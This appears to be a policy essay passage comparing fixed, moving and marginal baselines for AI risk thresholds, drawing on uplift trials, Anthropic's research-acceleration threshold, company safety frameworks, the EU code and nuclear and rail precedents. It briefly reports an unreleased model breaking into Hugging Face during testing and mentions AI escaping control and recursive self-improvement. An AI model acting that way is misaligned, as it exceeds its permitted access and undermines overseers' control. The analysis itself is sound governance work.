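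More immediately, uplift researchers are finding it harder to recruit people who have never used AI. They can take AI away from a control group during a study, but they cannot undo its earlier effects. Control participants who learned biology from a chatbot will do better than people who have never used AI, so the study will underestimate uplift. It will overestimate uplift if participants do worse because they have lost the habit of searching the literature themselves. Even a control group limited to internet access is no longer free of AI, because search engines now show AI-written answers.

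A baseline of 2023 models is easier to recreate than one with no AI. Researchers can give the control group an open-weight model from that year if someone has kept the weights, although participants will still have present-day habits and knowledge. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 would need search results from that year, which no longer exist, and arguably participants with the habits and knowledge people had then.

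Another approach is to compare each new model with its predecessor and add up the differences back to 2023, but the errors also accumulate. If each comparison measures the change in participants' success rate with an independent standard error of 5 percentage points, a chain of nine comparisons has a standard error of 15 points, enough to hide a substantial uplift.

A fixed baseline may also burden only the developers careful enough to adopt it. Suppose a rival publishes an open-weight model that gives attackers most of what they need. A careful developer must still count all the risk its own model adds over the fixed baseline and pay for filters that sometimes block legitimate biologists, while attackers download the rival's model. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused in such a situation, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful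 ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

A fixed baseline does put developers that comply with the limit at a competitive disadvantage, but a moving baseline lets one reckless company relax the limit for everybody. In the example of the two developers, once either has broken the limit and released its model, the increase in risk from the other's model falls from 0.4 points to 0.05, so the other may release its model too. A law can reduce the competitive disadvantage by applying the same fixed baseline to every developer it covers, though the disadvantage remains against developers it doesn't cover.

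A limit also need not be an automatic ban. Koessler and colleagues suggest that exceeding a risk threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. They list strategic considerations that a company weighs alongside the threshold, including how likely a competitor is to release a similar model soon. A developer could then report that its model adds 0.4 points over the fixed baseline, acknowledge that this exceeds the limit, and argue for release because a rival already offers the same capability. Whether or not the regulator accepted the argument, it would be considering an increase of 0.4 points rather than 0.05.

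## The case for limiting the ratio of risk to its baseline

A limit in percentage points requires an estimate of how often a harm occurs, and there are almost no cases of the worst attacks to count. A ratio avoids this problem, at least at first. Suppose that in any year someone attempts a certain attack with small probability *a*, and that the attempt succeeds with probability p0 without a new model and p1 with it. The yearly risk is then *a* × p0 without the model and *a* × p1 with it. Dividing the second by the first cancels *a* and leaves p1/p0, which an experiment can estimate.

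If 10% of participants complete a task unaided and 30% complete it with the model, the ratio of risk to its baseline is 3, whether people attempt such an attack once a decade or once every 10,000 years. The added risk is 2 percentage points a year in the first case and 0.002 in the second. Experts whose estimates of how often people attempt such attacks differ by a factor of a thousand can therefore agree on the ratio.

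For anyone writing policy now, the main advantage of limiting the ratio is that it doesn't require settling the disagreement about frequency, which will probably last. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that when companies set a limit at "significant" help for would-be attackers, each company must judge for itself how much help is acceptable, and it suggests that the industry agree on a definition. A multiple of the baseline risk, such as 2 or 5, would be one such definition.

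The cancellation works only if the model leaves the number of attempts unchanged. If 50% more people try because attacks are easier, a multiple of 3 in the experiment becomes 4.5 in the real world. Success in the experiment must also predict success in the rest of the attack. Suppose the 10% who can plan an attack unaided have a 5% chance of succeeding at the laboratory work that follows, but the extra 20% who need the model to plan it have only a 1% chance. The overall success rate then rises from 0.5% to 0.7%, a multiple of 1.4 rather than 3.

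### The Claude Opus 4 trial

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes at release), Anthropic compared multiples measured in experiments with stated limits. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, and another group also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25% and the Claude group 63%, each give or take 13 points, and Anthropic reported the uplift as a multiple of 2.53.

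Anthropic believed that a multiple of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, while 2.8 or less would keep the risk low. The result was below 2.8, but not by enough for Anthropic to rule out the need for stricter safeguards, and it released the model with them.

Anthropic derived the two limits from simple quantitative models. The inputs included the number of people who might have access to the AI model, their chance of success without it, and how far it would raise that chance or make a successful attack worse. Choosing the limits required considering the size of the underlying risk, although running the experiment did not. If a regulator will accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points, a multiple of 5 is the right limit for a baseline of 0.025% a year. If the true baseline is ten times higher, the same multiple permits an increase of 1 percentage point.

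Another problem is that the ratio compares average marks, not probabilities of success. A plan that earns 63% of the marks may still lack an essential step. Suppose only plans that score above 80% would work, and that one in 50 people scores that high unaided and one in five with the model. The multiple that matters is then 10, even if the average mark rises by a factor of only 2.5.

Anthropic's more recent system cards use categories to describe biological risk. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) treats the models as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern existing weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. Anthropic said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for previous models. In July 2026 it also assigned Claude Opus 5 to CB-1. The corresponding thresholds in its current policy do not specify a multiple of baseline risk. A category can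 reflect evidence that a single trial misses, but it is harder for outsiders to check whether a model belongs in it.

### Double the pace of AI research

The clearest ratio threshold now in use concerns the speed of AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes it because faster progress could make every other danger arrive sooner. A model would meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which Anthropic uses a multiple of 2, also meets the threshold.

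The doubling is relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Anthropic may either observe the doubling or expect it. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress will probably accelerate further if the trend continues.

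In Anthropic's example, effective scale grows by a factor of 81 in a year instead of the normal 9. The normal 9 comes from a tripling of computing power and a tripling of algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a developer gets out of the same computing power. Because growth compounds, the rate is the logarithm of the yearly factor, and log 81 is twice log 9.

The same numbers help explain why Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity. Suppose AI doubles the pace of algorithmic improvement, so that efficiency grows ninefold in a year while computing power still grows threefold. Effective scale then grows 27-fold, which is only 1.5 times the normal pace. To reach 81-fold without faster growth in computing power, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, or at triple its usual pace.

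The difference is large in practice. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research in 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that the rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores had sped up by a factor of 1.9. Self-ratings in an informal poll are weak evidence, but the gap would still be wide if they were heavily discounted.

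Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, described the threshold as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Readers could take this to mean doubled productivity, so Anthropic (2026) specified in April that it meant progress in capabilities. The current wording defines the baseline as the pace of progress without significant AI help and gives no dates.

A baseline that included AI help would hide a gradual acceleration. Suppose AI makes research 30% faster each year. Research speed would always be 1.3 times the previous year's, never reaching 2 times, but it would be 1.3 times the speed of research without AI in the first year, 1.69 times in the second and 2.2 times in the third.

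In Anthropic's view, comparing progress with the fastest past rate avoids the opposite error. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to half its old pace because the easy discoveries had run out, and AI restores the old pace. Progress is then twice as fast as expected without AI, but no faster than before. In its July 2026 revision, Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because other factors might keep slowing research as fast as AI speeds it up. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their more capable successors.

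That makes sense as a test for runaway acceleration, but it is a poor test of dependence on AI. Half of the progress at the company in this example would come from AI systems, and the company would already have a serious problem if those systems were untrustworthy. Anthropic covers that danger under a separate threshold for misaligned AI.

### Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold

Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that in an early November filing for its planned stock-market listing, the company said it still had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, but might soon meet it.

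Anthropic changed its position on 10 November, stating in a further amendment that it had determined "that we have met this threshold" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

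Expected doublings are worth counting because by the time an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

METR had published its own findings on 5 November. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. For benchmark scores alone, the figure was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The evidence is therefore consistent with a speed-up well below the threshold or far above it.

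METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' later report, thought that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

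The choice of denominator matters far more than the difference between 1.97 and 2. METR's figure of 1.9 compares recent progress with progress before October 2025. If AI had already made research 10% faster in that earlier period, recent progress would be 2.1 times as fast as it would be without AI.

But METR's attribution can also lower the multiple. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times its old level. Progress is then only 1.7 times as fast as it would be today without AI. Whether Anthropic has reached a doubling therefore depends partly on whether "the rate we'd expect" without AI refers to a continuation of the old trend or to an estimate for today. The old trend better fits the policy's separate requirement that automation be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, since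 a doubling over today's rate without AI would be entirely due to AI.

Outsiders cannot settle the question because they lack most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted this evidence, including forecasts for future models, on which the November determination partly rests. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster, and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

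Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, it plans to log all critical AI-development activity, use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, and do ambitious security research. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and is significantly redacted, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. A ratio of speeds is a reasonable trigger for measures like these because they are useful even if nobody knows how much danger the extra speed brings, though a permanent ban would be much harder to justify on the same evidence.

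### Large multiples, small multiples and missing baselines

For most harms, the ratio of risk to its baseline is a poor guide to how much damage a model will do, as Hazards A and B and the comparison of heart attacks with shark attacks showed. Limiting the ratio to 2 can rule out a model that triples a tiny risk but allow one that adds 5% to a very common harm.

A regulator could set a different ratio limit for each hazard, strict for common harms and loose for rare ones. This would work, but choosing the limits would require the baseline frequencies that ratios were supposed to make unnecessary. Ratios are more useful for comparing models that affect the same hazard. If one model triples attackers' success rate and another raises it by a tenth, the first deserves more scrutiny whatever the baseline is.

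A large multiple can also be an early warning. If a model makes some rare attack 50 times as likely, the added risk may still be tiny, but the model has probably removed an obstacle that kept the attack rare. The baseline may also be out of date, since it reflects how often people attempted the attack when it was difficult. A regulator could sensibly order an investigation in response, then use an estimate of the added risk to decide whether to restrict the model.

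For a new hazard, such as an AI system escaping human control, the baseline is zero and there is no ratio to calculate. Substituting a tiny guess doesn't help much, because the ratio then depends on the guess. If the new risk is one in 10,000 a year, the ratio is 100 with a baseline guess of one in a million and 100,000 with a guess of one in a billion.

### The American nuclear safety goals

Nuclear regulators had a similar problem, because the risk of dying in a reactor accident is zero where there are no reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) solved it in 1986 by using a much broader baseline. Its policy statement, *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants*, compares the risk from a plant with the ordinary risks that Americans already face.

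For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. In terms of the risk ratio, a plant may raise a neighbour's risk to at most 1.001 times the background. The NRC considered this increase small enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry.

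The conversion into probabilities is simple because accidents and cancer kill enough people for the background rates to be well known. The NRC's usual figure for fatal accidents is about 5 in 10,000 per person per year. Multiplying by 0.001 gives 5 in 10 million, or one in two million a year. For cancer, a background rate of about 2 in 1,000 gives 2 in a million, or one in 500,000. British regulators treat a risk of one in a million as broadly acceptable, which is twice the accident figure.

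This multiplication turns the ratio into a limit on added risk. NRC staff later adopted substitutes that engineers can analyse more easily, such as a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The goals guide the NRC's regulation of the industry, but individual plants do not have to prove that they meet them.

The ratio helps the NRC explain to the public why a given probability is small enough, but it also ties the limit to unrelated events. If an increase in road and overdose deaths raised the background accident rate by 40%, a literal reading would allow each plant to become 40% more dangerous. The NRC can avoid this by keeping the converted figure fixed.

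A regulator could use the same method for AI but would have to choose a baseline. Suppose AI creates a yearly risk of one in 10,000 of a deliberately caused pandemic. If the baseline is the existing risk of such an attack, and that is one in 100,000, AI has made the risk 11 times as high. If the baseline is all pandemics of that size, including natural ones, and their yearly probability is 2%, the ratio is only 1.005. The NRC's choice of all accidents as its baseline was easier to defend because people near a plant face both risks individually and the deaths are of a similar kind. The NRC's goals also have the same weakness as the British limits on individual risk. If applied to a danger that threatened everyone on Earth, a limit of one in two million per person would permit about 4,000 expected deaths a year.

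## The case for comparing a model with those already available

If anyone can download a model that gives detailed help with an attack, a second developer whose model refuses to help will stop few attackers. Meanwhile, a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions also blocks some from vaccine researchers, and delaying a release also delays any benefits of the model. Supporters of this comparison conclude that a developer should be held responsible for the difference its model makes, given the models people can already use.

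In the earlier example of two similar models, either one alone would raise the yearly risk of an attack from 2% to 2.4%, and both together would raise it to 2.45%. A filter that removes 90% of the risk a model adds would prevent 0.36 percentage points of risk on the first model released. If that model is already out without a filter, the same filter on the second would prevent 0.045 points, an eighth as much. The filter might also block 100,000 legitimate questions a year, whichever model it is on. If the second model would add no risk, filtering it would have no safety benefit.

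The case for comparing a model with existing ones is strongest when the existing model has open weights. Nobody can withdraw such a model, whereas a company that sells access to a closed model could add a filter at any time. Any developer can also download an open-weight model and test what it can do. The argument does not apply to the first developer to reach a dangerous capability, because no comparable model is available yet.

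OpenAI relies on a version of this argument, writing that a rival's release without comparable safeguards could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Anthropic made a similar point in its 2025 policy. Williams and colleagues found that other companies with such provisions do not explicitly justify them. The researchers suspect that competition is also a reason for the provisions, since safeguards take time and money, although no company says so.

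### The 2024 framework for open-weight models

Researchers first worked out this comparison in a dispute about open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, accepted that such models are hard to monitor but wanted evidence of how much danger they add. Their framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a conference on open AI, lists as follows:

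1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the existing risk without open models.
3. Analyse the existing defences without open models.
4. Present evidence or analysis of the marginal risk from releasing the weights.
5. Analyse how difficult it would be to defend against that marginal risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

To assess the phishing risk from open models, an analyst would start by describing the criminals and the fraud. Criminals already write phishing emails by hand or with closed models, and companies already have spam filters and login codes. The analyst would then look for evidence that open models increase the number of successful frauds, and ask whether better filters could stop the additional ones. Showing that an open model can write a convincing email would not be enough to establish an increase, because a closed model can write one too.

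Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. They attributed some of the disagreement about this risk to studies covering different steps of the risk assessment and making different assumptions. For example, one researcher might show that a model can explain a dangerous procedure, while another points out that the same explanation is in a textbook.

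People disagree about what to do while evidence is lacking. Some would allow open releases until a study finds added risk, and others would forbid them until a study rules it out. The framework does not resolve this disagreement, but it does identify the study both sides need, which they would have to repeat as models improve. Kapoor and colleagues were writing about the models of early 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, given suitable tools, could discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human direction.

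The baseline in the second and third steps is a world without any open models. In an earlier policy brief, Bommasani, Kapoor and others also recommended comparing open models with closed models or older technology. A developer that compares its new open model with last month's open models is therefore using a different baseline. It is assessing the effect of one more open model, whereas the framework is designed to assess the effect of open models as a group.

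The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, used the marginal approach in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It compared the risks and benefits of open models with those of closed models and other technologies. NTIA concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to justify restrictions at that time, or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, and prepare to act if the risks grew. This was a reasonable position for a government, which can change its policy later, but a developer is less able to wait because it cannot take back weights it has released.

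### What the company policies compare

Companies have since applied the comparison to individual models. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. One was Anthropic, and the other five had these provisions:

| Policy | What the comparison can change | Baseline it implies | What it leaves undefined |
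|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards a model needs | The present world, including another developer's less protected model | How large an increase in risk is "meaningful" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The recommended security for a model's weights | Publicly available models with weaker security | How similar the models must be, and whether closed models count |
| Meta, February 2025 (updated in 2026) | Whether a model meets the "critical" threshold | The world with everything except this model | What to do if a model only makes an attack more likely |
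| Microsoft, February 2025 | Whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | How much uplift is too much |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Whether a model meets the weapons or cyberattack threshold | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether existing tools include AI models |

OpenAI's provision is the most detailed. The company must rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability, without comparable safeguards. (In OpenAI's terms, High capabilities significantly increase existing dangers, and Critical ones create new kinds of danger.) OpenAI may then reduce the safeguards it requires in that area if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and publicly acknowledges the change. It must also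 keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information that supports this claim.

These conditions would prevent OpenAI from just copying the rival or keeping the change quiet. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and it does not promise to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves. The rival does not have to release its model for OpenAI to make the change. An unreleased model would be of little use to an attacker who had not stolen it, so OpenAI would then have trouble showing that its own release added no risk.

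OpenAI also takes rivals' models into account in its ordinary release decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, considers four things when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, including the "baseline risk from other deployments". This covers other developers' models that have crossed the same capability thresholds, and any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to this step, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a release without any announcement. It also doesn't explain whether a high baseline should count for or against release. A high baseline could make the risk added by the new model seem small, or it could leave less room for any added risk.

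OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for its High threshold in biology, so a rival's model cannot change whether an OpenAI model reaches it. It likewise measures help with AI research against its researchers' 2024 baseline. OpenAI can relax its response to a dangerous capability, but because these baselines are fixed, it still has to report that the capability exists. Microsoft, by contrast, considers open-weight models when it decides whether its model has a dangerous capability. If open models catch up, Microsoft could assign the same model a lower level, and readers might never learn that the model offered substantial help compared with a world without AI.

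Under Meta's 2025 test, a model met the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur "without this particular model". If two models can each supply the one step an attacker is missing, neither meets the threshold, because the attack could go ahead with the other. The same would be true of a third such model. The test is also all-or-nothing. A model that raised the chance of an attack from 1% to 50% would be extremely dangerous, but it would not meet the threshold, because the attack might have occurred without it.

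Courts have faced the same problem in asbestos cases. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who works at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause disease. Each mine can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because the others were just as careless. Some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they all helped cause.

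Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a new policy in April 2026, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which the company described as significantly updated and more rigorous. Meta's current test may therefore differ from the 2025 one. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), on the first model released under the new framework, concludes that safeguards "reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels". A company can make this claim about residual risk without comparing its model with anyone else's.

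Google DeepMind's provision concerns the theft of model weights. If a thief can already get an equally capable model more easily, stealing Google's adds little danger, and strong security for its weights is less valuable. This is one of the better uses of the comparison, at least when the other model has open weights. A closed model with poor security is available only to people able to steal it, and Google does not specify whether such a model counts as "publicly available".

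The company had gone further in February 2025, when it wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept the view that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them. That view may well be correct, but it supports a common rule for all developers at least as well as weaker safeguards at one company.

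Amazon's wording is the hardest to interpret. Its test is material uplift beyond public research and existing tools, and its only example of a tool is internet search. If AI models do not count as tools, the baseline is close to a world without AI, but if they do, the baseline changes with every model release.

No developer appears to have announced that it was relaxing safeguards under a provision of this kind. This is some evidence that OpenAI has not done so, since its marginal-risk clause requires an announcement. It is much weaker evidence about the other four companies in the table, because they make the comparison while setting a threshold or security level, and their provisions don't require them to report that another company's model changed the result.

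### OpenAI's framework since the summer of 2026

OpenAI's clause may not survive the company's planned changes to its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also found that Astra, then its upcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described the plan more mildly, saying that OpenAI intended to "evolve" the framework.

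Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold under the existing Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, described work on "a framework to codify" safety practices for training, which may or may not become part of the Preparedness Framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gave a further account of OpenAI's safeguards. But the company does not appear to have issued a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December, in which case the April 2025 clause was still in force.

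OpenAI spent the summer adding safeguards. Constantin reports that it made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20% more computing power. The marginal-risk argument would have been a poor reason to skip this monitoring, since another developer's lax testing would not have protected Hugging Face from OpenAI's model.

OpenAI's legal commitments may also restrict its use of the clause. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, contains no provision for matching rivals. When OpenAI (2026) published it, the company called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But under the newer document, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and this requirement would still apply if it reduced a safeguard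 under the marginal-risk clause.

That gives an uncertain amount of protection, because OpenAI does not put a number on acceptable risk or rule out taking rivals into account. The newer document also mixes its baselines. The second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons keeps the comparison with the tools of 2021. The lowest tier for cyberattacks covers help "equivalent to publicly available resources" but gives no date, so an open-weight model released last week could count.

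### The European Union's code of practice

The European Commission published its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models and treats comparisons differently in different places.

Each signatory writes its own criteria for the main decision, whether a model's risk is acceptable. It must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, and may add estimates of the risk itself. It must also leave a safety margin for errors and for later improvements in the model. It then judges each risk and the model's overall risk, and may proceed only if it finds them all acceptable. The code does not set a maximum probability or prescribe a baseline.

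A signatory can reduce some of its other work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. Under OpenAI's governance framework, for example, the company decides every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, and it does not consider an update necessary for a model that meets this test. Such a model can also be exempt from independent external evaluation.

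Under the code, a reference model must either have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the code was published. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, and the signatory must know enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. A developer will usually know this about its own earlier models but not about a rival's closed model. A rival's poorly protected model would therefore be hard to use as a reference, and using one would reduce the developer's paperwork but would not permit it to remove safeguards.

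The rule on security is much looser. Signatories must protect their models against theft and unauthorised access, but the code exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, whether or not that open model is safe. As with Google, the reasoning is that stealing a model is pointless if a better one is free. But the code does not define "inferior" for a model with uneven abilities. Suppose a model is worse than the best open model at most tasks but better at finding security flaws. Judged by its average score, it would need no protection, even though a thief could use it to find flaws that the open model would miss.

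The code has no matching exemption for safeguards against misuse and loss of control. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers appear to be allowed to compare their models with open models for security, but that it is less clear whether they may do so for safety. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the code, so the ambiguity is probably in the code itself.

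A company that wanted to make the comparison could point out that it writes its own acceptance criteria, and include rivals' models in its baseline. But the drafters included an exemption based on other models for security and not for safety, and the more natural reading is that they did so deliberately. Signatories must also judge the risk that stems from their own model, which is hard to reconcile with excusing that risk because of another company's model. Neither point is conclusive, and the Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, could settle the question with brief guidance.

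### The French rail rule

Supporters of comparison can point to the European transport principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than existing ones. French rail regulators call it GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". "Globally" means overall, so an operator may accept more of one danger in return for less of another. If an existing metro line has one expected death a decade from collisions and two from falls onto the track, a new line with two from collisions and one from falls would pass.

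Under GAMAB, the regulator doesn't have to decide how many deaths are acceptable in the abstract, because the public already accepts the existing system. The rule depends on that acceptance, and the metro line used for comparison had to satisfy a regulator before it could carry passengers. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, applies because the other developer's model lacks the safeguards that OpenAI considers necessary. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

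The two approaches also measure different things. GAMAB compares the new system's risk by itself with the old system's risk by itself, while the marginal comparison measures how much risk the new system adds to a world that already contains the old one. In the example of two similar models, suppose the limit on added risk is again 0.1 percentage points. The first model has no filter and adds 0.4 points by itself, so under GAMAB a regulator would not accept it as a reference. If it had a filter and added only 0.04 points, it could be the reference, and the second model would also have to add no more than 0.04 points by itself. Under the marginal comparison, the second model may go without a filter if the first has none, because it then adds only 0.05 points.

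Research on dangerous viruses is a closer precedent for the marginal comparison. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from another laboratory to be fairly low, whereas a new pathogen would bring new risks. But such laboratories operate under strict supervision, so here too the comparison is with institutions that have to meet a standard.

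Defenders of the company provisions can fairly reply that a regulator cannot delete copies of an open-weight model the way it can keep an unsafe train off the tracks. If the dangerous model is permanently available, a developer that compares its own model only with safe ones is ignoring that fact. This justifies counting the open model when estimating how many attacks a filter would prevent, but it does not make the open model an acceptable standard. The argument is also weaker for a closed model, which the rival or a regulator can still change. A regulator could combine the two ideas by letting developers count an open model they have tested themselves, while requiring any other reference model to have passed a safety review first.

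## How the choice of baseline changes which models cross a threshold

If a developer can justify a risky model by comparing it with the previous one, the next developer can justify another by comparing it with that model. Total risk can keep rising even if every comparison is accurate. Suppose the yearly risk of some attack is 1% in a world without AI, and each of ten generations of models raises it by 10% relative to the previous generation. Suppose also that attackers always switch to the newest model, so older models add no further risk once it is released.

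A regulator could use a moving baseline, comparing each model with its predecessor, and allow a risk ratio of up to 1.2 or an added risk of up to 0.25 percentage points. Or it could use a fixed baseline, comparing each model with the world without AI, and allow a risk ratio of up to 2 or an added risk of up to 1 percentage point.

| Generation | Yearly risk | Added over previous generation (limit 0.25 points) | Added over fixed baseline (limit 1 point) | Ratio to fixed baseline (limit 2) |
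|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21% | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 1.33% | 0.12 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.46% | 0.13 | 0.46 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 1.61% | 0.15 | 0.61 | 1.61 |
| 6 | 1.77% | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.77 |
| 7 | 1.95% | 0.18 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| 8 | 2.14% | 0.19 | 1.14: over | 2.14: over |
| 9 | 2.36% | 0.21 | 1.36: over | 2.36: over |
| 10 | 2.59% | 0.24 | 1.59: over | 2.59: over |

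Each generation's risk is 1.1 times the previous generation's, so no model exceeds either limit on the moving baseline. Against the fixed baseline, the eighth generation exceeds both limits at once, because the two limits coincide when the baseline is exactly 1%. By the tenth generation, the yearly risk is nearly 2.6%.

In this example, the limits on the fixed baseline are looser, but some models still exceed them while staying within the stricter limits on the other baseline. If the regulator had applied the stricter limits to the fixed baseline, the second generation would have exceeded the ratio limit and the third would have exceeded the limit on added risk.

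Developers could also increase risk by much more than 10% a generation without breaking the limits on the moving baseline. If each model used the full ratio of 1.2, the yearly risk would reach 6.2% after ten generations. If each added the full 0.25 percentage points, it would reach 3.5%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. A ratio limit permits such growth, but under a limit on added risk, the permitted total rises by the same amount with each release, so its growth speeds up only if developers release models more often.

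A limit on added risk would stop the sequence in the table at the eleventh generation, which would add 0.26 points. But its developer could release the same improvement in two steps of about 0.13 points each, and both would pass. The regulator could prevent this by limiting the increase over a year instead of over a release, though it would then have to keep a record of the risk a year earlier.

### Risk creep

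Many models, each adding too little risk to cross a threshold by itself, may together increase risk significantly. The Frontier Model Forum calls this pattern "risk creep". Other writers call it the boiling frog effect, after the story of a frog that stays in a pot because the water heats up slowly. Ziosi and colleagues use the image to describe a rise in "absolute risk" (total risk) that nobody detects because the baseline keeps shifting.

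They add that the problem may get worse when companies have no shared baseline and measure themselves against one another. Three developers with identical eighth-generation models could report three different results. One compares its model with the seventh generation and reports an added risk of 0.19 points. Another compares its model with a world without AI and reports 1.14 points. The last to release compares its model with the other two and reports zero. All three reports are accurate, but a reader comparing them would think that one model was dangerous and another harmless.

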